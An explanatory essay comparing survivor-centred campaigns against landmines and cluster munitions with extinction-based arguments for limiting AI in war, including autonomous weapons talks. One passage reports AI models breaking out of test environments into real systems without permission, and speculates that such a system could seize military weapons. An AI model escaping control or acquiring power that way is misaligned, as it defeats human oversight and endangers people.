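# Victims or all humanity: two ways of arguing for limits on AI in war

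## What do campaigners mean by humanitarian disarmament and by the risk of extinction from AI?

People who want legal limits on artificial intelligence (AI) in war argue for them in two different ways. Some follow the campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions, which brought injured survivors before governments and asked for a ban on the weapon that had hurt them. Others warn that AI could kill everyone, and ask governments to act while they still can. Both arguments can lead to the same demands, and sometimes one person makes both. But they rely on different people's deaths or injuries to move the listener, and campaigners and critics now disagree about whose should.

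### Humanitarian disarmament

Humanitarian disarmament is an approach that bans or restricts weapons because of the suffering they cause and requires help for people already harmed. Much of the theory comes from Bonnie Docherty, who teaches at Harvard Law School. She has investigated cluster munition attacks for Human Rights Watch and worked on the treaty that banned those weapons, so the standard definition comes from inside the movement. Docherty defines the approach by its purpose, process and provisions.

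Humanitarian disarmament aims to protect people, whereas older treaties mainly protected states. Docherty (2010), in *Ending Civilian Suffering*, gives the conventions on biological weapons (1972) and chemical weapons (1993) as examples of the older kind. Governments negotiated them largely to remove a threat to their own security, though civilians also benefited. In a humanitarian treaty, protecting civilians is the main goal and state security is secondary. Docherty admits that the two kinds overlap, since a treaty written for security can spare civilians and a humanitarian one can make states safer.

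*Humanitarian Disarmament* (Docherty, Pytlak and colleagues, 2023) describes the process as a partnership of willing governments, UN bodies, the Red Cross, campaign groups and survivors. People whom a weapon has injured or bereaved give first-hand accounts, called survivor testimony, to the public or to negotiators. Survivors also lobby, because they know from experience what injured people need. The partners can negotiate outside the UN's usual forums, as they did to win the mine and cluster munition bans. They can also work region by region. *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026), a guide for campaigners from the International Human Rights Clinic with Docherty as lead author, recommends regional meetings partly because they give more voice to the Global South. This term covers the poorer and mostly formerly colonised countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and the Pacific,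 which do not act as one bloc.

Docherty looks for treaty provisions that impose absolute bans, provide remedies and require states to cooperate in carrying both out. The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty has all three. Its members promise never to use, make, keep or transfer antipersonnel mines. They have four years to destroy their stockpiles and ten to clear mined land, though other members can vote to give them more time for clearance. States that can afford it must help pay for mine victims' care, rehabilitation and return to social and economic life. This is an early form of victim assistance, a treaty duty to provide such care and support to people harmed by a weapon.

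The list of treaties the movement counts as its own has grown. In 2010 Docherty named two, the Mine Ban Treaty and the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, which bans large weapons that scatter dozens or hundreds of small bombs over a wide area. By 2023 Docherty and colleagues had added the 2013 Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates arms sales but bans no weapons, and the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. They also included a 2022 declaration on the use of explosive weapons in towns and cities, which is a political promise rather than a treaty.

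The International Human Rights Clinic credits 94 members of the Mine Ban Treaty with destroying more than 55 million stockpiled mines. But it also records that Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland left the treaty in 2025 and 2026, and that Lithuania also left the cluster munitions convention. Ukraine suspended the mine ban in July 2025, which the Clinic considers unlawful. All six states cited national security, the way of thinking that humanitarian disarmament set out to displace.

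### Autonomous weapons

The movement's main unfinished task is to limit autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines them in nearly the same words. The ICRC (2026) explains that such a weapon strikes when its sensors detect something that fits a general target profile, so the person who activated it cannot know in advance exactly whom or what it will hit, or when or where. This definition excludes drones fired by a pilot watching a screen and software that recommends targets to an officer who then decides, although both have figured in civilian deaths and often come up in the same debates.

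Governments have also come close to agreeing on a definition. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from a UN-backed group of government experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, defines such a weapon as a combination of arms and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target". The agreement is provisional because the group considers no point settled until it has agreed on all of them.

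The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 treaty that bans or restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists five of these protocols. The treaty has 128 member countries, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). They have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 and decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

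Stop Killer Robots is an international coalition of more than 300 civil society groups that has campaigned since 2013 for a treaty on autonomous weapons. It wants the treaty to prohibit systems that target people or that cannot be used under meaningful human control, and to regulate the rest.

The coalition has spent years asking for a humanitarian treaty at the CCW. Docherty classes the CCW as a hybrid forum, not a humanitarian one, because its members openly try to balance military needs against human suffering.

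Much of the case against autonomous weapons is unrelated to extinction. In August 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the president of the ICRC, Mirjana Spoljaric, renewed a joint call for bans and restrictions. They warned that the world is close to crossing "a moral red line" (Al-Monitor, 2026), by which they meant letting machines target human beings on their own. They would presumably object to that even if the machines never made a mistake.

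### Extinction as a reason to act

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. This includes outcomes that people would survive, such as a dictatorship that nobody could ever remove. Extinction framing is narrower and means arguing for action on AI because it could kill all or nearly all people. The term describes the reason someone gives, not the policy they want, so people can use extinction framing to argue for a weapons treaty, a pause in AI development or more research money.

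The best-known text on the risk of extinction from AI is a single sentence published on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and goes on to place AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the leading AI companies.

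### The mine ban's preamble and the 2023 statement

In the preamble of the Mine Ban Treaty, governments gave their reasons for banning a weapon. It opens with the people whom mines "kill or maim", hundreds every week, most of them civilians and many of them children. It then describes refugees who cannot go home and economies that cannot develop. By contrast, the single sentence of the 2023 statement identifies no such victims. It presents everyone as at risk, equally and in the same way, and does not describe what AI would do to them.

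The harms also differ in timing. Mines were already injuring people when diplomats finished the text, and the preamble notes that the harm continues for years after soldiers lay them. Extinction would happen in the future, if at all. The Center's press release does acknowledge present harm, though the sentence that people signed does not. In the release, the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, lists malicious use, misinformation and disempowerment as immediate risks, and asks industry and governments to address them while also confronting the threat from future systems.

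In the preamble to the mine ban, governments speak, and they credit the "public conscience", the Red Cross and Red Crescent movement, the International Campaign to Ban Landmines and other non-governmental groups. They don't credit survivors, who appear only as mine victims to whom states owe care. Examples of injured people speaking for themselves have to be sought in the campaign rather than the preamble. The 2023 statement draws its authority from the expertise of its signatories. The press release lists winners of the Turing Award (computing's highest honour), writers of standard textbooks and the most cited scholars in their fields. It also lists the chief executives of companies that build the technology, whereas the mine ban's preamble mentions no mine manufacturers.

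The two approaches also differ in how clearly they identify who must act. Each state that joins the Mine Ban Treaty takes on duties with deadlines. The 2023 statement calls for a "global priority" without specifying whose. In the press release, Hendrycks names the AI industry and governments around the world, and gives cooperation against nuclear war as the model.

Some of this contrast exists because the two texts are different kinds of document. Diplomats wrote the preamble to introduce a finished treaty, at the end of a campaign that had begun in 1992. The Center wanted one sentence that hundreds of people could sign despite disagreeing about much else, and fewer would have signed if it had listed victims, duties and deadlines. Redrafting would not remove the difference in who is harmed and when, though, because a text about extinction cannot point to people whom extinction has already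 injured.

### The warnings of September 2026

Campaigners and researchers continued to frame AI as an extinction risk after 2023. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and posted on X that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, reported that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

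Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that two colleagues still at Anthropic publicly backed Coxon. Evan Hubinger leads the company's work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend. Hubinger's personal estimate of the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years was more than 10%. Hubinger added that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Samuel Marks, who leads research there on supervising very capable systems, wrote of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)" and said that more senior employees tend to be more worried.

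These are reports of what well-placed people believe. Outsiders cannot check them the way a doctor can examine an amputee. The Axios journalists called them impossible to validate, but argued that it would be reckless to ignore staff who see unreleased models. Critics suspect that the companies exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and to invite rules that favour the biggest firms. That suspicion has more force against companies than against any one employee, and it has little against Coxon, who had just quit.

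### How a warning about extinction becomes a warning about weapons

None of the three was writing about weapons in particular. The most direct link to weapons is loss of control. Huamani reports that in the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that their models had broken out of test environments and got into real computer systems without permission. Coxon expects systems that can hack anything and acquire power and resources of their own. If Coxon is right, such a system could take over the weapons of an army that lets software control them. This is conjecture, because the incidents Huamani reports did not involve weapons.

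The ICRC lists escalation among the dangers of autonomous weapons, and it could happen without an AI turning against its operators. Two opposing systems could each respond correctly to the other's moves, but so quickly that a skirmish became a war before any commander could step in. Between nuclear powers, that could end in nuclear war, one of the risks that the 2023 statement listed alongside extinction from AI.

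Cheap machines could also be used for mass killing. A massacre with rifles takes many people willing to fire them. Small armed drones that find their own targets would remove that limit, and a government or militia could kill as many people as it could afford drones for. It is hard to see how even an atrocity on that scale would lead to extinction by itself. This route is the closest to the concerns of humanitarian disarmament, because the dead would be particular people in a particular place.

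In Geneva, the two groups of campaigners already borrow a little from each other's arguments. The CCW's conference of November 2026 ended without a commitment to binding rules, and its members gave themselves until 2028 to work out some kind of instrument. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a group better known for warning about extinction, complained to ABC News that the weapons "enable atrocities" while states talk. Nicole van Rooijen, who directs Stop Killer Robots, told the press that delay "puts civilians and humanity at risk". *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) quotes her alongside another statement by Tegmark.

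People disagree about whether the borrowing helps. Experiments can test one part of the dispute, the distraction hypothesis, which holds that attention to extinction reduces concern for present harms. The erasure charge is the wider complaint that extinction framing hides the people whom AI-enabled force already harms or is most likely to harm first, many of them in the Global South. The coalition reply is that a danger to everyone gives everyone a reason to join, including governments and voters who have never been moved by the suffering of strangers.

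## How did survivors of landmines and cluster munitions help get those weapons banned?

Survivors joined the campaign against landmines after it had begun, when doctors, aid workers and human rights investigators had already gathered much of the evidence. The survivors changed how diplomats talked about mines and, more clearly, what the resulting treaty promised to people already hurt. A decade later, campaigners against cluster munitions brought in survivors again. One of them, an Afghan teenager, became known for changing his government's mind at the last minute, which he did with help from others.

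In *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998), the political scientists Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink asked why international campaigns succeed on some issues and fail on others. They found that campaigners organised most effectively around legal inequality and around bodily harm to vulnerable people, especially when they could tell a short, clear story about who was responsible. People in very different cultures can see what is wrong when a child loses a leg. If only a step or two separates a decision from the injury it causes, governments have little to dispute.

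Landmines fit this account well because a single footstep can link the weapon to the injury, but it is harder to identify who is responsible. According to UNODA's history of the mine ban, Patrick Leahy, a US senator, met a disabled boy in a Central American hospital who did not know who had made or laid the mine that injured him. Jerry White, an American student who lost a foot in 1984, did know. As he recounts in UNIDIR's *Framework for a Mine-Free World* (1999), a collection from the UN's disarmament research institute, Syrian soldiers had laid Soviet-supplied mines in the Golan Heights as they retreated in 1967, and one exploded under him on a hiking trip seventeen years later. Nobody was going to put those soldiers on trial, so campaigners blamed the weapon and any government that insisted on keeping it.

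### Evidence from hospitals

The ICRC began drawing attention to mines in the 1970s. Until then, armies had mainly used antipersonnel mines to protect perimeters, but new types could be scattered from a distance and spread through places where civilians lived. Over the following decade, the ICRC brought officers, diplomats and aid groups together with doctors who had treated mine injuries in Cambodia, Afghanistan, Mozambique and Angola. Human Rights Watch and Physicians for Human Rights then published a field report, *Landmines in Cambodia: The Coward's War*. In October 1992, these two groups and four others founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in New York.

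This work gave campaigners an advantage that came from knowledge and had little to do with emotion. Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch, a co-founder of the campaign, recalled at a 2018 conference (summarised by Docherty and colleagues) that governments relied on such groups to understand the subject: "We knew more than they did." Diplomats could check what a survivor told them against surgeons' records from several countries.

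A personal meeting could still prompt action when a report had not. After seeing the boy in the hospital, Leahy set up a War Victims Fund in 1988 that paid out $5 million a year, partly to groups considering a wider campaign. He also sponsored a moratorium on American mine exports, which became law in October 1992. Both came before survivors had their own organisation.

### The Landmine Survivors Network in Vienna and Geneva

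White founded the Landmine Survivors Network in 1995 with Ken Rutherford, an American aid worker whose car had hit a mine in Somalia two years earlier. The network put injured people in touch with rehabilitation services and trained survivors to counsel each other. By 1999 it was working in Bosnia, Jordan, Eritrea, Ethiopia and Mozambique. It also tried to get survivors into the meetings where governments were discussing mines.

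The first of these was in Vienna in September 1995, where members of the CCW were reviewing their rules on mines. Survivors from Afghanistan, Cambodia and the United States addressed the delegates. Abdul Rahman Sahak of Afghanistan asked them to imagine lying in blood between life and death, and called for a total ban on production. Rutherford described seeing a foot on the floor of the car and trying to put it back on. He said he survived because he had a radio, aeroplanes to evacuate him, and more than $300,000 of medical care. UNIDIR's collection puts the cost of treating and retraining a survivor in a poor country at about $9,820, and White estimated that fewer than one in ten had access to proper care.

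White used the speech to attack some governments' view that armies could go on using mines if they fenced and marked the minefields. White had walked into an unmarked minefield in Israel, a small state that takes security very seriously, and told the delegates that fences break, signs fade or get stolen, and mines shift in the ground. An expert could have made the same argument, but would have found it harder to be as convincing.

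White recalls that most of the diplomats were respectful but that no one quite knew what to do about survivors' needs. At a follow-up meeting in Geneva in early 1996, survivors who had travelled a long way found that those needs were barely being discussed. The CCW conference closed on 3 May 1996 with tighter rules on mines but no ban. The survivors' moving testimony had not been enough in a forum where every member had a veto. *An international ban on anti-personnel mines* (Maslen and Herby, 1998) describes widespread dismay at the failure. Maslen and Herby both belonged to the ICRC delegation that later helped negotiate the ban.

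### The Ottawa Process

The governments that wanted a ban then left that forum. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited states to negotiate a treaty and return to Ottawa to sign it by the end of 1997. The resulting talks are known as the Ottawa Process. The Arms Control Association, an American research group, called them unprecedented in arms control because like-minded states and campaign groups worked outside the UN, and without the major powers, to seek a global ban on a major weapon. The final conference met in Oslo in September 1997 under rules that allowed delegates to decide by vote, so no single country could block the treaty. Delegates finished the text on 18 September, and 122 governments signed it in Ottawa that December.

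Survivors appealed to both the public and the negotiators. In August 1997, about three weeks before the Oslo conference opened, White and Rutherford helped guide Diana, Princess of Wales, on a visit to injured people and their families in Bosnia. According to Macauley, in *The Journal of ERW and Mine Action Issue 17.3*, they argued for a clause on victim assistance as well as a ban, and the clause's wording later became the starting point for debate about what states owe to survivors. No earlier arms control treaty had contained such a clause.

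Campaigners also wanted to attach such stigma to mines that even governments outside the treaty would hesitate to use or sell them. Goose reported in 2024, in *International Campaign to Ban Landmines Presentation for Mine Ban Treaty Panel*, that there had been no confirmed trade in antipersonnel mines since the 1990s. Fewer than a dozen states outside the treaty still produced them or reserved the right to. Some of those states may simply have had enough mines already, so stigma may not be the only reason for the lack of trade. But low demand alone probably doesn't explain three decades without a confirmed sale, because many armies and armed groups went on using mines.

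### The Oslo Process and the Ban Advocates

Norway repeated the method for cluster munitions, launching the Oslo Process in 2007. Governments adopted the treaty text in Dublin on 30 May 2008. Campaigners had formed the Cluster Munition Coalition in 2003, but the 2006 war between Israel and Hezbollah gave them their chance to win a ban. Israel fired large numbers of cluster weapons into southern Lebanon, and UN peacekeepers later found unexploded munitions scattered across the landscape. In *Afghanistan Signs Cluster Bomb Treaty* (Gibbs and Semple, 2008), Jody Williams, who had coordinated the landmine campaign, said that without those attacks there might have been no treaty.

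The charity Handicap International supported a group of survivors called the Ban Advocates, who lobbied governments during the Oslo Process. One of them was Soraj Ghulam Habib, a 17-year-old from the Afghan city of Herat who had lost both legs to an unexploded cluster munition seven years earlier. He was in Oslo, in a wheelchair, when the treaty opened for signature on 3 December 2008. He had woken up that day expecting Afghanistan not to sign the treaty. "I was crying with sadness", he told the Cluster Munition Coalition (2008). He then saw the Afghan ambassador sign it.

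First-hand accounts support much of the story campaigners like to tell, that Habib changed Afghanistan's policy by talking to the ambassador. Habib met the ambassador, Jawed Ludin, at the conference. According to CRIN's *Cluster Bombs* (2008), a news agency report republished by a children's rights network, he explained his own situation and said that the people of Afghanistan wanted a ban. Ludin told Gibbs and Semple that until that morning Afghanistan had not planned to sign. He attributed the change to pressure from human rights organisations and victims, including Habib. Ludin also told AFP's *Some 100 countries sign ban on cluster bombs* (2008) that President Hamid Karzai had been heavily lobbied in the previous days, and called the decision "a tribute to victims". In its formal statement to the conference, reported by the Cluster Munition Coalition, the Afghan delegation thanked three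 Afghan citizens, Soraj, Suleiman and Firoz, by first name.

All of this comes from Habib, Ludin and the delegation, and an ambassador celebrating the signing had every reason to give generous credit to a boy in a wheelchair. American officials had no such reason, so their account is a useful check. In *Demarche to Afghanistan On Cluster Munitions* (2008), a confidential State Department cable sent four weeks later, they complained that Karzai and the foreign minister had assured them in February that Afghanistan would not join. Karzai had then overruled the foreign minister at the last moment without consulting Washington. Even the treaty's supporters who had been lobbying in Kabul had not expected it, and parts of the Afghan foreign ministry still seemed unaware of the decision a week after the signing. This account shows that Karzai made the decision suddenly and personally. It does not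 mention survivors, though the officials may not have known who had spoken to Karzai or what had persuaded him.

Ludin gave Gibbs and Semple another reason. The Afghan government had opposed the treaty for two years because it feared a ban would hamper the war against insurgents. Article 21 removed much of that difficulty by letting members fight alongside countries that have not joined, such as the United States. The State Department noted that the war in Afghanistan was a major reason other governments had wanted the article. Karzai was also quarrelling with Washington by then, mostly over air strikes that killed civilians, and signing was an easy way to show some independence.

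Most likely, the article allowed Afghanistan to sign, the quarrel made signing attractive, and Habib and the other survivors gave Karzai a reason to act that week and a good way to explain his decision publicly. Without the survivors, Afghanistan might have signed a year later, or never. But they influenced only whether one country joined, because negotiators had settled the text six months before.

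After Afghanistan signed the treaty, the State Department instructed its embassy to urge the Afghan government to read Article 21 as allowing US forces to store, move and use cluster munitions on Afghan territory. A Human Rights Watch analyst told Gibbs and Semple that the United States had not used the weapons anywhere since 2003. Afghanistan ratified the treaty on 8 September 2011, according to the Cluster Munition Coalition's *Afghanistan ratifies cluster bomb ban* (2011).

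### What the two treaties promise to the injured

The Mine Ban Treaty's duty to help victims is one sentence in Article 6, which is about international cooperation. The duty binds only members "in a position to do so", so a government that wants to do little can say it is not in a position to do more. The treaty does not define a mine victim or specifically require the government of a mined country to plan for its own injured citizens.

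In *The Landmine Victim Assistance Responsibilities of States Parties*, Rutherford argued against that excuse, saying that every member could provide some kind of assistance. Rutherford put the number of survivors at more than 300,000 and the cost of rehabilitating them at over $3 billion across ten years, a large sum for poor countries but not for the world. Survivors kept pressing the point after the treaty was finished. In February 1998 the landmine campaign formed a working group on victim assistance, organised by the Landmine Survivors Network. The group grew from nine member organisations to more than forty, according to Human Rights Watch.

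The Convention on Cluster Munitions is far more detailed. Article 2 defines cluster munition victims as people who have died or have suffered physical or psychological injury, economic loss, social exclusion or serious damage to their rights because of these weapons. The definition includes their "affected families and communities", so a widow who has lost her husband's income is a victim in her own right, and so is a village that cannot farm its land. People who had lived with the aftermath would find this obvious, since a whole household can be ruined when one member loses a leg.

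Article 5 makes the state where the victims live responsible for helping them, whether or not it feels able to. That state must provide medical care, rehabilitation and psychological support suited to people's age and gender, and must help them take part in social and economic life. It must also collect data, draw up a plan and a budget, and put somebody in government in charge. It may not favour cluster munition victims over people with the same needs from other causes, such as road accidents. The state must also "closely consult with and actively involve" victims and the organisations that represent them. The drafters of the 2017 nuclear weapons ban later took up the idea of duties to victims.

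Neither treaty gives survivors compensation, which White said in 1999 many of them were starting to demand. Under the cluster munitions treaty, the country where the bombs landed is mainly responsible for dealing with them. A member that dropped them before it joined is only "strongly encouraged" to help clear them, and other members must contribute if they are in a position to do so, a loose condition that also appears in the 1997 treaty. Most of the unexploded munitions in Laos date from American bombing, yet the main responsibility lies with the Laotian government, and the United States remains outside the treaty.

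Survivors' influence is easier to see in these clauses than in the bans. Many people wanted to get rid of mines, for different reasons, but far fewer were asking governments to pay for prostheses and job training, and survivors led that effort.

### Weak weapons and willing governments

Campaigners in the 1990s had to persuade defence ministries that they could manage without mines, and their best witnesses were generals. After the Gulf War of 1991, Alfred Gray, a retired commander of the US Marine Corps, said, "We kill more Americans with our own mines than we do anyone else." The ICRC held seminars at which officers met campaigners and diplomats. Nearly all the participants accepted that mines had some military use but thought that the harm to civilians, the difficulty of clearance and the cost to poor countries far outweighed it. ICRC lawyers worked out how a ban would fit into the older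 law against weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. According to UNODA's history, these legal arguments mattered more in the diplomatic debates than emotional pleas, which campaigners used mainly to win over the public.

Supportive governments mattered at least as much. Canada, Norway, Austria and South Africa were the core of a small group that trusted the campaigners and was willing to go ahead without the great powers. The end of the cold war also helped by giving middle-sized countries more room to lead.

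The United States is a good test of what testimony can do by itself. It had Leahy in the Senate, American survivors who could speak to their own government, and generals who doubted the weapon. Congress unanimously supported Leahy's export moratorium in 1992, and President Bill Clinton at first favoured a ban. But Clinton grew reluctant after confrontations with the military leadership over other matters, and the United States never signed the mine ban treaty. Survivors could not overcome armed forces that wanted to keep the weapon, at least when those forces had influence with the president.

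States that take a negotiation out of a consensus forum can still be hurt by the consensus rule there, and can still use it. In November 2008 the United States was trying to negotiate a weaker agreement on cluster munitions inside the CCW. The State Department complained that 25 of the ban's strongest supporters blocked it by demanding almost the same terms as in their own treaty. Those states could risk getting no agreement in the CCW because they already had a ban.

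### The results so far, and the states that left

Treaty members have destroyed tens of millions of mines, and 32 members have finished clearing their land, according to the International Human Rights Clinic. The effect on casualties is harder to measure. White wrote in 1999 that mines killed or maimed more than 26,000 people a year, but that was an estimate. Today's figures count recorded cases and include other unexploded ordnance, so the two can't be compared directly. UNODA's history credits the treaty with greatly reducing the number of victims, and the number has very likely fallen at least somewhat.

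Landmine casualties have risen recently. Global Issues' *Landmine casualties hit four-year high as treaty setbacks deepen* (2025) put the 2024 total at 6,279, citing the Landmine Monitor, the campaign's annual count. The total rose 10% to 6,929 in 2025. *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026), from MAG, a British charity that clears mines, reported that 84% of the people killed or injured were civilians. Clearance teams also released less land as safe than before.

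Much of the increase comes from wars and their aftermath in countries that never joined the treaty. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) gives 1,891 casualties for Myanmar, where both the army and its opponents lay mines, and 1,602 for Syria, where families are returning to contaminated homes. Together these two non-members account for half the world total. This is more evidence for the ban than against it, though it also shows how little a ban can do for people whose rulers refuse it. Armed groups also laid new mines in a dozen countries, some of which are treaty members.

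Five members have left the landmine treaty. The Baltic states filed their withdrawals on 27 June 2025, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August (Human Rights Watch, *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban*, 2025). Each withdrawal took effect six months later. All five countries have borders with or near Russia, which uses mines widely in Ukraine. Ukraine suspended the treaty instead. It could not have left in the same way, because a withdrawal cannot take effect while the country is at war. The Landmine Monitor has since found that Ukraine has been using mines.

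Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga have joined the treaty, which still has 162 members. The five departures cannot explain the casualties of 2025, since none took effect until the last days of that year. But Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) attributes part of the total to new use, production and acquisition of mines. The danger is that more states will now feel free to leave the treaty.

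The withdrawals also help show what the ban depended on. Survivors can describe an explosion as well now as they could in 1995, and surgeons still hold the same view of what mines do to a leg. But governments near Russia no longer believe they can do without mines. The Clinic's campaigners add that public fear of war has made people more willing to accept national security arguments and less interested in protecting civilians generally. A Finn or a Pole who imagines a victim today may well picture someone under Russian occupation, and think of mines as protection.

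### Are survivors displayed or heard?

The legal scholar Makau Mutua (2001), in *Savages, Victims, and Saviors*, accused the human rights movement of repeatedly telling the same story, in which a savage state or culture harms a helpless victim and a saviour, usually from the West, comes to the rescue. The victim in this story is typically poor and not white, and does nothing except suffer. The criticism is easy to apply to photographs of amputees in a campaign leaflet, although Mutua was not writing about weapons.

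Parts of the landmine campaign's history support that claim. Its six founding organisations came from the United States, France, Germany and Britain. Two of the best-known survivors were American men with excellent medical care. White said that he might be "the luckiest landmine survivor in the world", and he knew that he had been invited to the podium in Vienna to put an American face on the issue. When the treaty was ready to sign, the official photographs showed mainly older men in dark suits.

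But survivors had seen the problem early and objected to it. White disliked the word "victim" for anyone who was recovering, because it implied helplessness. Survivors founded and ran the Landmine Survivors Network, and Sahak went to Vienna to make a demand as well as to tell a story. In *The Principle and Practice of Inclusion*, a speech to the mine treaty's members, White (2000) asked for survivors to take part in everything that concerned them and proposed training some as "survivor advocates" to monitor how governments carried out the treaty. Eight years later, the cluster munitions treaty made consulting survivors a legal duty. Members of the mine ban made a similar promise in their 2019 Oslo Action Plan, though as a political commitment.

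These safeguards meet Mutua's objection only if survivors can use them, which takes money. Funding for humanitarian organisations fell by more than 30% between 2024 and 2025. Alma Taslidžan of Humanity & Inclusion, the charity formerly called Handicap International, told the Clinic that the cuts had left her colleagues unable to bring survivors to conferences. Stricter visa rules, especially in the United States, keep others away from UN meetings in New York. The movement has also been slow to diversify its leadership. Experts at the 2018 Harvard conference named lack of diversity as one of the movement's significant challenges. Eight years later, the fourteen campaigners whom the Clinic interviewed for its guide were based in Europe, Latin America, the Middle East and North America. None was based in sub-Saharan Africa or South-East Asia, where mines injure many people.

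The legal duty to consult survivors also has a gap, because it covers the help a government gives them but not its decision to leave the treaty.

### Does banning one weapon excuse the others?

Neil Cooper, a British scholar of the arms trade, made a different complaint in *Humanitarian Arms Control and Processes of Securitization* (2011). He argued that when campaigners single out a few weapons as uniquely cruel, they help make the rest look acceptable. Rich countries give up arms they can spare and keep selling the more profitable ones. Expensive precision weapons gain a reputation for being humane because people compare them with the banned ones. If Cooper is right, the survivors' success harmed people injured by other weapons by making those weapons seem more acceptable.

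The history of the mine ban supports campaigners' reply that banning one weapon can make the next one harder to defend. When NATO bombed Yugoslavia in 1999, during the Kosovo conflict, its unexploded cluster bombs had much the same effect as mines, and some people criticised the landmine movement for having neglected them. Williams answered in UNIDIR's collection that without the movement no one would even have been thinking about the problem, and that governments were beginning to worry about further bans. The cluster munitions treaty followed in 2008, and many of the same campaigners then moved on to the arms trade and the bombing of towns.

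Cooper's argument is stronger on how governments defend the weapons they keep. In 2008 American officials justified cluster munitions by comparing them with bigger bombs. One official told reporters that a cluster bomb could destroy the antennas on a roof without bringing the building down. The Pentagon also promised that from 2018 it would use only types that left no more than 1% of their bomblets unexploded. It dropped that deadline in 2017, and in 2023 the United States sent older cluster munitions to Ukraine.

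The cluster munitions treaty contains the best example of what worried Cooper. Article 2 exempts weapons that carry fewer than ten explosive submunitions, if each one weighs more than four kilograms, can destroy or deactivate itself electronically if it fails, and is "designed to detect and engage a single target object". Governments banned the kind of bomblet that had injured Habib but allowed a small class of more expensive ones that find their targets with their own sensors.

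## How can a campaign built on victims oppose a weapon that has had few?

Four years after governments exempted those sensor-guided submunitions, some of the same campaigners, including Steve Goose and Jody Williams, set out to ban weapons that find their own targets. They knew how to run such a campaign. But as far as anyone knew in 2012, the weapons they feared had never hurt anybody, so there were no survivors to speak to diplomats as Rutherford had about losing his foot.

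*Losing Humanity*, published by Human Rights Watch and the International Human Rights Clinic in November 2012, made the opening argument. It argued that machines would be bad at telling civilians from fighters and at judging how much harm to bystanders an attack could justify, and that there might be nobody to put on trial when a machine got this wrong. But Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, had predicted that software might one day kill fewer civilians than soldiers do, because it feels no fear or anger and has no need to shoot first to protect itself. Both sides were making predictions, and neither could point to an actual case.

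### Why the cause was hard to place

In *"Lost" Causes* (2014), the American political scientist Charli Carpenter asked why human rights and humanitarian organisations adopt some problems and ignore others that look just as bad. A few large organisations, such as Human Rights Watch and the ICRC, are at the centre of a network of smaller ones. Donors, journalists and diplomats start to take a cause seriously when these large organisations adopt it, and the causes they decline usually make little progress. Carpenter ran focus groups with the officials who make these choices and followed the promoters of three causes, including a ban on autonomous weapons.

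These officials consider other organisations as well as victims when choosing causes. *Explaining the Advocacy Agenda* (Carpenter, Duygulu and colleagues, 2014) found that officials gave five kinds of reason for taking up a cause or leaving it, including the political climate and the reputation of whoever was proposing it. When discussing particular causes, they repeatedly cited two kinds. These were the nature of the problem, such as who suffers and who is to blame, and relations within the network, such as whether another organisation already covered the subject or whether a new campaign would get in the way of an existing one.

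Autonomous weapons did badly on both counts at first, because they had injured no one and sounded like science fiction. The people promoting the cause were also outsiders. The roboticist, physicist and two philosophers who founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in 2009 understood the technology but had not worked on the mine or cluster munition bans. Limits on military robots also looked more like old-fashioned arms control than help for civilians.

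By 2012 the cluster munitions treaty was in force and the people who had won it were free to start something else. Once Human Rights Watch and Jody Williams joined, the cause of limiting autonomous weapons had a coalition within months, though the weapons still had no victims. Carpenter also studied the campaign against infant circumcision, whose activists can speak about their own bodies and which very many men could join, but the big human rights organisations would not take up the cause. Three cases can't establish a rule, but they suggest that a campaign can begin without victims if the right organisations want it, and that having victims doesn't guarantee it will begin.

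### The ban on blinding lasers

Campaigners had one good precedent for acting early. In October 1995 the members of the CCW adopted a protocol that prohibits using or transferring laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently. The ICRC, which had pressed for the ban, described it as the first since the 1868 ban on exploding bullets to stop a militarily useful weapon before it reached the battlefield.

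Delegates adopted the protocol at the Vienna conference where Rutherford, White and Sahak had spoken about mines. Over the same three weeks, the same governments refused to ban mines, even though mine victims were in the room, and banned blinding lasers, which had no known victims. The most likely explanation is that a mine ban would have required governments to give up more. Most armies had mines in their stores and plans for using them. Blinding lasers were prototypes, or products that a Chinese company was just starting to market, and the Pentagon had dropped its opposition to a ban a few weeks earlier.

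Human Rights Watch and the Clinic drew on this history in *Precedent for Preemption* (2015), which argued that governments could ban autonomous weapons in the same way. The precedent shows that a forum bound by consensus can act on a danger that lies mostly in the future. It fits autonomous weapons less well in other respects, because the drafters of 1995 could define the weapon by the injury it was built to cause, which blind people and eye doctors could already describe. Nobody can define an autonomous weapon that way, because a drone that picks its own target leaves the same wounds as a piloted one.

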